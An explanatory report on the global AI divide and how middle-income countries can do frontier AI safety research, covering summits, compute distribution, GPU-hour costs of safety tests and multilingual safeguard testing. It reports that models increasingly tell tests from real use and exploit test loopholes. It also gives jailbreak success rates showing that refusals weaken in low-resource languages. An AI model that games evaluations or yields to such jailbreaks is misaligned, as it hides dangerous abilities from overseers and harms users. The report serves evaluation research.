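# The global AI divide and how middle-income countries can take part in frontier safety research

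## What the AI divide is and which countries are in the middle

The global AI divide is the unequal distribution among countries of computing power, data, skilled people and access to the most advanced AI models. Companies in the United States and China train nearly all of the strongest systems, and people almost everywhere use them. The divide affects economic growth, public services and who can study the dangers of the strongest models, because that research needs the same computing power, skilled people and model access as building them, though usually in smaller amounts. A government with none of these must rely on foreign companies or governments to tell it whether the systems its citizens use every day are safe.

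### Internet access, use and inputs

Two other gaps often go by similar names. The older one is the digital divide between people who can get online and people who cannot. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* put internet use at 93% of people in high-income countries, 54% in lower-middle-income countries and 27% in low-income ones.

The other gap is in the use of finished AI products such as chatbots. Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* (2026) cites a Microsoft estimate that 24.7% of working-age people in the Global North used AI tools in late 2025, compared with 14.1% in the Global South, a loose name for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. These averages hide large differences between countries. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) states that over 50% of the population uses AI in some countries, while adoption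 probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

The AI divide is a gap in what goes into building AI, and it can stay wide while the gap in use narrows. Middle-income countries generated more than 40% of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Viet Nam, according to the World Bank. That is less than middle-income countries' share of the world's population. High-income countries have 17% of the world's population but accounted for 87% of notable AI models and 91% of venture capital funding.

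The digital divide contributes to the AI divide. Okolo and Raji (2026) describe how in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*. Weak schooling reduces the number of students who could go on to technical degrees. Universities that teach AI often lack the computers and specialised staff for advanced work, and strong graduates leave for better-paid jobs abroad. Poor internet connections make it harder to collect and process local data, so models represent local languages and customs badly. Each step is plausible, but good internet access alone is not enough for a country to overcome the AI divide. Nearly everyone is online in the more than 80 economies that the World Bank classes as high-income (many of them tiny), but Brookings reports that only 32 countries of any income level host data centres specialised for AI.

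### The four parts of the divide

Compute is the processing power used to train, run or test AI models. Developers and researchers measure it in arithmetic operations or in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour's work by a graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that does most AI calculation. Data means the text, images and recordings that models learn from, and the sets of questions that researchers use to test them. Talent means people who are trained to do this work and have jobs that keep them doing it. Research access is what a developer allows an outsider to do with a model, from typing questions into a public chatbot to examining the model's internal parameters before its release.

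India has much more of some of the four than of others. It has a large pool of engineers, and Okolo and Raji cite research that names Bangalore among the world's emerging AI hubs. Yet according to the World Bank, all lower-middle-income countries together, including India, held only 5% of the world's co-location data centre capacity (space that operators rent out to other firms) in June 2025. Research access is distributed differently again. An engineer in Bangalore can buy the same chatbot subscription as one in California, but the subscription doesn't entitle either of them to test the next model before its public release.

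The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025 (UN News, 2026), uses a wider definition. According to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance, Investment*, the panel also counts the capacity to regulate AI and to influence international rules as part of the divide, and it found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no active part in the main discussions of AI governance. One reason to leave influence out of the definition is that including it would settle in advance whether a country short of chips can still gain a say, which is a question to investigate.

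The panel returned to the subject in November 2026. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises its conclusion that countries can build AI capacity in several ways, and that developing frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) is only one of them.

### Middle-income countries and middle powers

"Middle-income" has an exact meaning. Every July the World Bank sorts economies by gross national income (GNI) per person, roughly what a country's residents earn in a year divided by their number. Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026) gives the thresholds that apply from July 2026 to June 2027:

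| Income group | GNI per person in 2025 (US dollars) |
| --- | --- |
| Low | 1,175 or less |
| Lower-middle | 1,176 to 4,635 |
| Upper-middle | 4,636 to 14,375 |
| High | more than 14,375 |

A middle-income country is one in either of the World Bank's two middle income bands. Income per person at the top of this range is about twelve times that at the bottom. Our World in Data's *How does the World Bank classify countries by income?* explains that a country's group depends only on its own income per person, not on how other countries are doing.

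Income per person can be a poor guide to a country's position in AI. In July 2026, six economies moved to a higher World Bank income group and none moved down. *Who moves up and why?* (World Bank, 2026) attributes Viet Nam's move to fast export-led growth and Jordan's to revised national accounts, which showed an economy nearly 10% larger than previously estimated. Togo moved mainly because a census cut its population estimate by 11.7%, which raised income per person. These revisions did not give Jordan or Togo any more researchers or chips. Income groups still matter in practice because they inform which countries can obtain development aid and concessional loans, which have easier terms than market loans.

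"Middle power" is a looser term from international relations for a country, at any income level, that has some international influence but is not a great power. Some scholars identify middle powers by the size of their economy, population and armed forces, others by their conduct, especially a habit of working through coalitions and international bodies. Canada and Australia are standard examples by either test, and many writers include Brazil. India's size makes it harder to place, and some call it a rising great power.

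Several countries that matter to safety research fit these categories awkwardly. *World Bank Data Country Classifications July 2026* (ACPE, 2026), an American pharmacy-school accreditor's copy of the Bank's list, lists South Korea as a high-income country. South Korea has serious AI developers, and two of them, LG AI Research and Naver, were among the companies that reviewed the *International AI Safety Report*. But American companies make the strongest models, followed by Chinese companies, and South Korea is behind both. It is therefore a mid-sized country and a middle power, but not a middle-income country. Kenya or India cannot simply copy the parts of its approach to safety research that depend on a rich country's budget.

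China is the opposite case, an upper-middle-income country that is also a great power, with companies that train models at or near the frontier. Human Progress' *China Nearly Enters the World Bank's High-Income Group* gives its GNI per person as $14,230, just $145 below the high-income line. China's position distorts the statistics as well as the vocabulary. The World Bank reports that upper-middle-income countries hold 18% of co-location data centre capacity, but that figure includes China's, so a reader can infer very little from it about Brazil, which is in the same group.

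Income and technical strength evidently do not decide which countries take part in government cooperation on AI safety science. Singapore, which is rich and very small, has taken part since that cooperation began, though writers on diplomacy more often call it a small state than a middle power. Kenya is the only middle-income country in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a ten-member group through which governments work together on testing advanced AI. The Eastleigh Voice's *Kenya yet to reach upper-middle income status in new World Bank classification* confirms that Kenya remained in the lower-middle-income group in July 2026, despite a long-standing national goal of leaving it. India is in the same income group and has a vastly larger technology industry, but it is not a member of the network.

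### What counts as frontier safety research

Frontier safety research studies how to find, measure and reduce serious risks from frontier models. Governments gave the word "frontier" its official sense in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. They applied it to highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of "today's most advanced models", along with some narrow systems that could cause comparable harm. The frontier moves as models improve, so a model at the frontier in 2023 is well behind it now, and a laboratory that can study only old models gradually loses its ability to do frontier safety research.

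The risks at issue are mainly deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks or making biological weapons, and loss of control over systems that do not act as people intend. Bengio and colleagues defined the scope more narrowly in their 2026 report than in their first, in 2025. They left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, partly because the UN panel covers wider ground. This scope is open to dispute. In a foreword to the 2026 report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote that for India and the Global South safety is closely tied to inclusion and to the readiness of institutions. According to the UN Innovation Network, people can get round a model's safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data. This weakness is a failure of inclusion and also makes the model easier to misuse, so the two views of safety overlap in at least this case.

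Five kinds of work make up most of the field, and their requirements differ a good deal.

| Kind of work | What researchers do | What it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluating dangerous capabilities | Set a model hard tasks, such as breaking into a test network, and measure how far it gets | Access to current models, subject experts, compute for many repeated runs |
| Testing safeguards | Try to get a model to give help that its developer meant it to refuse | Permission to attack the model, skilled testers, speakers of many languages |
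| Alignment training | Change how a model learns so that it pursues the goals people intend | Parameters that researchers can alter, and the most compute of the five |
| Interpretability | Examine a model's internal activity to find out how it produces its answers | Downloadable parameters, specialised mathematical skill, moderate compute |
| Incident analysis | Collect and reconstruct cases in which deployed systems caused harm or nearly did | Reports and logs from companies and users, investigators, little compute |

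A country with few chips can thus do some kinds of this work far more easily than others. Incident analysis depends on getting records from companies, and testing safeguards in Swahili depends first on people who speak Swahili. Governments have concentrated on evaluation, which is getting harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Repeating an older test on a newer model may therefore reveal less than it once did, so a country new to the field needs people who can design tests as well as run them.

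### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed a declaration at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, on 1 and 2 November 2023. Nine of the countries are now classed as middle-income: Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Türkiye and Ukraine. They accepted the declaration's reference to "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and resolved to support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". Around the time of the summit, the British government launched a public body to test advanced models, which it described to the UK Parliament as the world's first AI Safety Institute. It also commissioned the scientific review that became the *International AI Safety Report*. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, has led the review from the start.

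The group shrank at the second summit, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Twenty-eight countries and the EU took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, but only ten of the countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration. The same eleven parties adopted an annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024). They proposed an international network whose members might share information about models, monitor incidents, and jointly build evaluations and datasets. The International Network grew out of this proposal. In the declaration, also published by the UK government, the leaders promised to "bridge AI and digital divides between and within countries", but every country that signed was high-income, so lower-income countries had no part in founding the network. Kenya, which had attended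 the Bletchley summit, did not sign and joined the network later.

The AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 reversed the pattern. Participants came from more than 100 countries, and 61 countries and regional blocs signed the final declaration, including China but not the United States or the United Kingdom, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, Laura Caroli's analysis for CSIS, a Washington think tank. Caroli judged that safety had almost disappeared from the official documents, which dealt with access, jobs, sustainability and investment. Days later, the UK AI Safety Institute was renamed the AI Security Institute.

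India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi on 18 and 19 February 2026, the first in a middle-income country. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, lists 87 countries and two international organisations as endorsers, including the United States, the United Kingdom and China. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91. The declaration covers affordable access, skills, energy and adoption. It also has a section on secure and trusted AI, based on voluntary measures, but the words "frontier" and "safety" don't appear in the declaration. The summit's closest commitment to safety research was a separate voluntary one, which Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* describes as a plan for governments and organisations to develop datasets, benchmarks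 and expertise for evaluating AI in under-represented languages.

The summits turned away from safety in Paris, under a rich host. There the US vice president, JD Vance, argued for limited regulation and more investment, and the New Delhi summit continued the shift. Nine middle-income countries had earlier endorsed the Bletchley text, which warned of catastrophe, so the idea that poorer countries joined and wanted to talk about development instead does not explain the change very well.

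The United Nations now offers a second track, in which every member state has a place. The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which has a strictly scientific mandate, published its *Preliminary Report* (2026) in July, with authors from Brazil and Senegal as well as the United States and China. That month governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the panel's work is meant to inform. Geneva will also host the next AI summit on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026).

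## Who has computing power, and how much safety research needs

Most frontier safety research, unlike sending delegates to a summit, requires some computing power. Published estimates of who has computing power differ widely, largely because some count the AI chips inside a country's borders and others count the chips its companies own anywhere in the world. Neither count measures how many chips the country's researchers can use.

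### Location and ownership

In *The AI Divide*, Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026), of the American think tank the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote that the United States and China "command 90 percent of global computing power". "Command" could refer to location or ownership, and other estimates close to 90% are for quite different quantities. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, estimated that in May 2025 the United States contained about three-quarters of the performance of the world's GPU clusters and China 15%, for a total of about 90% by location. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work.

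The newest estimate by location is lower. In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI used customs records to estimate in October 2026 that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves roughly 18% for all other countries combined. This estimate is probably more reliable than the 2025 shares, which come from the *GPU Clusters* dataset. Pilz, Rahman and colleagues (2025) estimated that their dataset covered only 10–20% of the world's cluster performance, although they thought the overall distribution was broadly representative.

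Being rich does not guarantee a country much of the remaining 18%. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the European Union's 2025 share of high-performance AI compute below 5%, and reports no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation in Australia, Italy or South Korea. Africa and Latin America together have 3%, according to Brookings. Brazil has 1% of data centres worldwide but only 0.2% of computing power, according to panellists at a 2025 Internet Governance Forum session summarised in Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI*.

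The gap between Brazil's two numbers shows that counting data centres can be a misleading way to measure computing power. The World Bank reports that low- and middle-income countries hold 23% of data centre capacity, but that figure includes China and covers co-location space, where firms keep all kinds of servers, so it can't be compared directly with the 3% figure. A census by Oxford researchers has a similar weakness. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they found 132 cloud regions (clusters of linked data centres) with AI chips, of which 27 were in the EU, 26 in the United States and 22 in China. If these counts were used to measure computing power, the EU would appear slightly ahead of the United States.

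The census is more useful for showing where the hardware is. The 132 regions are in 33 countries. Of these, 24 have hardware suitable for training models, and the other nine have hardware suitable only for inference, which means running models that are already trained. Brazil is the only host country in South America, and South Africa is the only one in Africa. The researchers covered nine large cloud companies, so they missed smaller local providers.

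Ownership is even more concentrated than location. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share alone at about a quarter, equivalent to some five million Nvidia H100s, a GPU that researchers use as a unit to measure computing power. Chinese companies together own just over 5%, about half the share located in China. Smuggling may explain much of the difference, because the ownership figure excludes chips that entered China in breach of American export controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the median would raise the Chinese share to about 8%.

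In smaller countries, the company running a data centre is often foreign. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) uses public reports to examine 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% by value, and 56% by value among projects with reported AI uses. Operators from the host country accounted for 11% by value. These figures are rough because investment stands in for computing capacity, data collection stopped in 2024, and the operator could not be identified for 36% of the total value. The operator's nationality matters because American and Chinese laws can compel companies to hand over data they store abroad. Kenya is one of five countries in the dataset with both American and Chinese operators. India is among those with large projects that have no identifiable American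 or Chinese operator.

### Compute that researchers can use

Most frontier developers do not own the chips on which they train and run their models, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026). They rent them from cloud companies, and universities can do the same. Epoch AI also found that the top frontier developers leave a lot of the world's AI compute to other users. A researcher in Nairobi with a grant could in principle rent GPUs in Virginia, but would need dollars and would have to compete with commercial customers.

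Nobody appears to have measured how much compute academic and public researchers can use worldwide. The closest indicator is private companies' share of AI computing capacity, which rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Public clusters still grew by a factor of 1.8 a year, so public researchers have more compute than before but a smaller share of the total. Conditions at individual universities can be much worse than these averages suggest. A New York Times report, republished by the NZ Herald, describes an Argentine university's AI hub as a converted room where wires ran between ageing chips.

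India shows that a country can have many AI chips that its researchers make little use of. By March 2026 its national AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission, had signed up 38,231 GPUs for shared use. By August it had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). If both figures describe the same pool, the approved hours would keep all the GPUs busy for about ten days. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reported in October that the private companies supplying the GPUs would probably sell capacity to foreign firms as well.

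### What a safety test costs in GPU-hours

Whether having little compute is a serious handicap depends on the task. A common rule of thumb is that running a language model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), one to multiply the parameter by a number and one to add the result to a running total.

A model with 27 billion parameters requires 2 × 27 billion, or 54 billion, operations per token. If a GPU performs 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 30% of the H100's rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic, it performs about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour.

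The two tests below are the same size as joint exercises run by members of the International Network. The chat test gives two models 699 prompts in each of 10 languages and allows up to 1,000 tokens per answer. In the agent test, a model uses software tools to attempt 119 tasks ten times each, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

| Job | Tokens | Operations | GPU time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
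| Chat test, two models | 14 million | 7.5 × 10¹⁷ | about 40 minutes |
| Agent test, one model | up to 3 billion | up to 1.6 × 10²⁰ | up to about 150 hours |
| Large training run | not needed for the estimate | 10²⁶ | about 93 million hours |

The estimate leaves out several things, most of which would raise the cost. A GPU generating text spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, so it runs well below the assumed speed unless it serves many conversations at once. An agent repeatedly processes a growing record of its own work, and the rule omits the extra computation that long texts require. Evaluators often use a second model, called a judge model, to grade the answers, which takes more compute. They also repeat failed runs and adjust prompts and tools to draw out a model's best performance. GPUs may sit idle while an agent waits for a program to finish. The estimate also excludes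 salaries, although translators will cost far more than GPUs for the chat test. Other omissions would lower the cost, since agents often finish before they reach the cap and many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token.

If the tests need ten times as much computing as estimated, the chat test would take seven hours on one GPU, and the agent test would take about 1,500 GPU-hours, or eight days on a standard server with eight GPUs. A university in a middle-income country could run either test. Even without the same tenfold increase, the training run would need about 60,000 times as much computing as the agent test, or more than ten years on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs.

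A developer may not need a run of that size to reach the frontier. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that outsiders' estimates have typically been too high. Reaching the frontier may therefore take less compute than many people assumed, but even a run of 10²⁵ operations would take 9.3 million GPU-hours on the assumptions above, almost exactly the research allocation that India had approved for all 237 projects together. That figure excludes the many experiments that come before the final run, and Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

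### Which safety research is within reach

Incident analysis needs hardly any AI compute, and testing safeguards through conversation needs minutes or hours of it. Evaluating agents takes more, in proportion to the number of tasks, the number of attempts and the length of each attempt. For example, a cap of 25 million tokens would raise 150 GPU-hours to 1,500 before any other correction. Evaluators who test a company's closed model over the internet need no GPUs for the model itself, because the company runs it and charges by the token.

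Interpretability research requires access to a model's parameters, so it depends on open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Passing a billion tokens through the 27-billion-parameter model to record its internal activity takes about 50 GPU-hours by the same rule, and training the tools that interpret the recordings adds to that. Memory can be a tighter limit than speed. In the usual 16-bit format, this model takes up 54 gigabytes and fits on a single 80-gigabyte H100. A trillion-parameter model takes up two terabytes, which is too much for three servers with eight of these GPUs each.

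Alignment training varies the most in how much computing power it needs. Training takes roughly three times as many operations per token as running a model, because the computer must also work out how to change every parameter. Training the 27-billion-parameter model on a billion more tokens would therefore take about 150 GPU-hours, no more than the agent test. Reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at each task and learns from the scores, can take many times longer. Even so, a team with one or two servers can study how training makes a mid-sized model more or less deceptive.

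Nearly every public laboratory, in rich and poor countries alike, lacks the computing power for some safety research. These laboratories cannot train a frontier model from scratch in two different ways to find out which is safer, follow how dangerous abilities emerge over a full training run at frontier scale, or repeat a large developer's reinforcement learning to check its account of the results. Teams without large clusters must study smaller models and hope the findings carry over, or persuade a developer to cooperate.

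### Subsidised, pooled and donated compute

India has the largest subsidy scheme of the main middle-income cases. The IndiaAI Mission, which has a budget of ₹10,372 crore (about ₹104 billion), pays private companies to make GPUs available through a common portal. According to *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026), start-ups, small firms, universities, researchers and government agencies may apply. Officials decide based on eligibility, the hours requested and the subsidy needed, and they review large requests more closely. The price is about ₹65 per GPU-hour, which is less than one US dollar and well below international rates. At that price, the chat test above costs about ₹45 and the agent test just under ₹10,000.

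The scheme has grown quickly, though delivery lagged behind announcements. By June 2025 suppliers had installed about 17,300 of the 34,333 GPUs the government had approved, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission*. The total of 38,231 comes from a minister's statement to parliament in March 2026, which also broke down the first 190 projects by type of applicant. *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026) lists 78 with government bodies and 46 with start-ups and small firms. How much of the compute went to safety research is not clear from this breakdown. The subsidy rates favour building models. The government pays the whole cost of compute for training foundation models (large general-purpose models that others adapt) and 40% for other work, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under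 IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*.

Users have complained to Singh about a seven-day limit on leases, past breakdowns at AIRAWAT (a national AI supercomputer), and a mix of chips that suits inference better than frontier training. These problems are serious for a company training a large model but matter less to evaluators, who mostly do inference. Even if the agent test needed ten times as much computing as estimated, evaluators could finish it within seven days on two servers. Breakdowns would still hurt them, since an interrupted agent run may have to start again.

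Experts in India also disagree about who should get GPUs first. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads the research and development arm of the Indian Institute of Science, told Singh that researchers on multilingual language processing and safety should get a baseline allocation with little paperwork. Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY wanted to concentrate the GPUs on a few strong players, because building frontier models depends heavily on scale. An allocation for safety research would barely reduce the supply for model builders, since a hundred agent tests of the size above would use about 15,000 GPU-hours, or 0.16% of what India has approved.

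Few middle-income countries can afford a pool like India's, and safety evaluation alone is a weak reason to build a large cluster. A 256-GPU cluster would finish the agent test in about 35 minutes and then need other work. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) puts the power demand of a cluster that size at 0.39 to 0.59 megawatts, depending on the building's efficiency. In a hot climate, evaporative cooling could use roughly 14,000 to 24,000 litres of water a day. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that cheap land and labour help very little, because chips and other computing equipment make up most of the capital cost and sell at similar prices worldwide. In their model of ten countries, speed of construction matters most, and they advise governments against subsidising data centres with scarce public money.

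Neighbouring countries can share a machine instead. South Africa's publicly owned Centre for High Performance Computing gives computing time to researchers and institutions across the Southern African Development Community, a regional bloc. Brookings presents it as a model of pooled demand but gives no figures for how much AI research the neighbours do on it. In a white paper on evaluating AI's abilities in cyberattacks, the Paris Peace Forum (2026) gives a different reason for pooling, which is that teams can't compare or build on each other's findings when each uses its own benchmarks, compute and access to models. It attributes the problem more to how funders allocate money than to a shortage of it. That argument applies to rich countries too. A shared facility could hold common test environments and records, which may be more useful to a small institute than the GPU-hours.

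Cloud credits, which companies give researchers to spend on the companies' own services, are quicker to arrange than either. Winsta (2025), in *The Hidden Costs of AI*, describes them as often short-term, inconsistent or biased towards places that are already well connected. This evidence is thin, because Winsta summarises earlier work and doesn't track any particular programme. Still, the worked example suggests that a grant of a few thousand GPU-hours can cover a complete evaluation, but a team can't plan several years of alignment research around credits that may lapse.

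Evaluators can also reduce the resources they need. France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) has published advice for teams short of time, compute, access or expertise, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) summarises in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). INESIA advises teams to settle first which decision the test will inform, for whom, and what results would change the next step. They should then start with light tests, run deeper ones only where they find a signal, and state the limits of their work in the report. For the agent test, a first pass with one attempt per task and a cap of 250,000 tokens would take about an hour and a half of GPU time, a hundredth of what the full test needs.

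The saving carries a risk, because a low cap can stop a model just before it succeeds. A light test that finds nothing is therefore much weaker evidence than one that finds a dangerous ability. The International Network, in guidance that AISI describes in the same place, advises evaluators to keep refining their methods for drawing out a model's abilities, which takes repeated runs. INESIA's advice is most useful for deciding where to look, but a team that wants to tell its government that a model lacks some dangerous ability will need the larger budget.

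### Imported chips and export rules

All of these remedies depend on imported chips. India's National e-Governance Division acknowledges in a blog post, *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support*, that GPUs are "primarily manufactured in one country". Most of the chips in the Oxford census were Nvidia's, and manufacturers in Taiwan made the vast majority of them, ITPro reported. Epoch AI expects China's Huawei, the obvious alternative supplier, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips.

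A one-off purchase also quickly shrinks as a share of the world's computing power. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. A country would have to increase its purchases at the same rate to keep its share of new compute. For safety research, the more practical worry is that the models worth testing will become too large for the memory of older servers.

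American export rules in 2026 mainly affect China. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, the licensing policy for Nvidia's H200, a more powerful successor to the H100, requires evidence that sales to China will not reduce the capacity available to American customers. As of April 2026, Chinese customers were generally allowed to rent cloud compute outside China, according to Epoch AI. These rentals can put them in competition with local researchers for GPUs.

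The rules also affect middle-income countries indirectly. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a pattern that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling. Such evidence gives the US government a reason to watch sales to third countries more closely. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped chip sales to most of the world, including India, Brazil and Kenya. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

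Richardson and colleagues argue that the United States could regulate compute already installed abroad through the American companies that operate it. Commercial "sovereign" services, which Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell to governments that want more control, offer only partial protection. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* found that these services often rearrange a country's dependence on foreign suppliers. A university that buys and runs its own eight-GPU server has no foreign operator, though it still depends on foreign spare parts and software. One such server could handle both of the tests costed above.

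## Data, languages and safety tests outside English

A university with its own server can run a safety test, but it also needs people to write the prompts and judge the answers. For a test in Swahili or Telugu, those people can be harder to find than the GPUs, and most of them live in middle-income countries. Language may therefore be these countries' comparative advantage in safety research, meaning the work they can do while giving up the least of everything else. Whether it is depends on why safeguards fail outside English and what skills it takes to find out.

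### Training data, test data and local knowledge

Developers need huge amounts of training data, including examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and the number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to how much exists. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that Telugu is the 18th most spoken language in the world, yet no large model listed it as a supported language when members of the International Network tested models in it. French makes up 4.3% of the pages in a recent edition of Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers train on, and models handle it well. Researchers call a language "low-resource" if it has little digital text and few language-processing tools, however many people speak it.

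A few hundred prompts, with rules for judging the answers, are enough for a usable test, so a small team can produce one.

People need to know local law and culture to write a realistic prompt or decide whether an answer does harm in a particular place. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of *jeonse*, a Korean system in which tenants hand over a large lump-sum deposit, which fraudsters can steal by forging property records. Translating an English list of crimes into Korean would not reveal this scam. Safety researchers have paid little attention to languages other than English. *XL-SafetyBench* cites a survey of nearly 300 safety publications, over 90% of which ignored other languages entirely.

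### Why safeguards weaken in other languages

Developers teach models to refuse harmful requests mostly with English examples, and this training often doesn't carry over to other languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that several families of models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones.

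The models largely detected the harm in these requests but answered them anyway. The researchers measured how strongly the models' internal activity marked each request as harmful. In most of the 23 languages, this signal separated harmful from harmless requests with a score above 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This suggests that training had failed to connect detection with refusal, rather than that poor performance in a language had kept the models from detecting harm.

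In other cases a model does not understand the request, which can make it look safe. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found that GPT-4o Mini's refusal rate was 46 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English, but that low measured harm in Yoruba often reflected poor comprehension. *AfriGuard* (2026) also warns against mistaking poor comprehension for safety, since an evaluator may count a garbled, useless reply as a refusal. A useful test therefore has to distinguish between refusals, harmful help and misunderstandings.

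In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) worked with 12 European languages and found that training only in English did not make models safe in the other languages, even for the same kinds of harm. They also found that multilingual training could improve safety without lowering scores on a test of general knowledge.

Literal translations of English prompts make poor safety tests for two reasons. First, translation can accidentally change the request. Vij and colleagues found that where an English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, the Malay version used *menyalin*, "to copy", which sounds innocent. Second, even an accurate translation can describe a crime that few local people would recognise.

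*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the second problem in English and seven African languages. GPT-5.2 gave harmful help on 2.6% of directly translated prompts and on 10.9% of prompts that native speakers had adapted to African settings, for example by asking about cheating in Ugandan school exams. The rate also rose in English alone, from 1% to 7%, so language does not explain most of the increase. The comparison is imperfect because the adapted prompts were also more detailed, but it suggests that local knowledge affected the results of this test more than translation did.

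### The International Network's multilingual exercise

Members of the International Network carried out the main intergovernmental test of this problem in the months up to February 2025. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the work, with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). They tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili and Telugu. They published the scores as Model A and Model B without revealing which was which.

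The full English set had 699 prompts in five categories of harm: 251 on jailbreaking, 148 on privacy, and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Jailbreaking here meant tricking a model into ignoring its instructions, for instance into revealing a password it was instructed to keep secret. The participants produced over 6,000 new translations, mostly by correcting machine translations or having native speakers check them. Singapore then ran the prompts through both models, and a separate judge model graded the answers. Human annotators in the participating institutes then graded the same answers, and their grades overrode the judge model's where the two differed.

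The main measure was the acceptability rate, the share of answers that were relevant and did not enable harm. Model A averaged 85.1% and Model B averaged 73.7%. Both models were usually somewhat worse outside English, but every language stayed within roughly 10 to 15% of the English result. Japanese and Mandarin also scored below English, so the gap was not limited to low-resource languages.

Results on jailbreaking prompts were much worse than these averages. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, acceptability on these prompts was only about 50% for at least one of the models. Japan's team found that attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. For the other model, the rates were 33% in Japanese and 23% in English. South Korea's team looked at 127 cases in which the Korean and English answers differed in substance. The attack worked only in Korean in 98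 of these cases and only in English in the other 29.

Surprisingly, English did worse than other languages on privacy. Its acceptability rate was about 8% below that of the best other language for Model A and about 14% below for Model B. English answers often opened with a warning and then gave the private information or offered to help find it.

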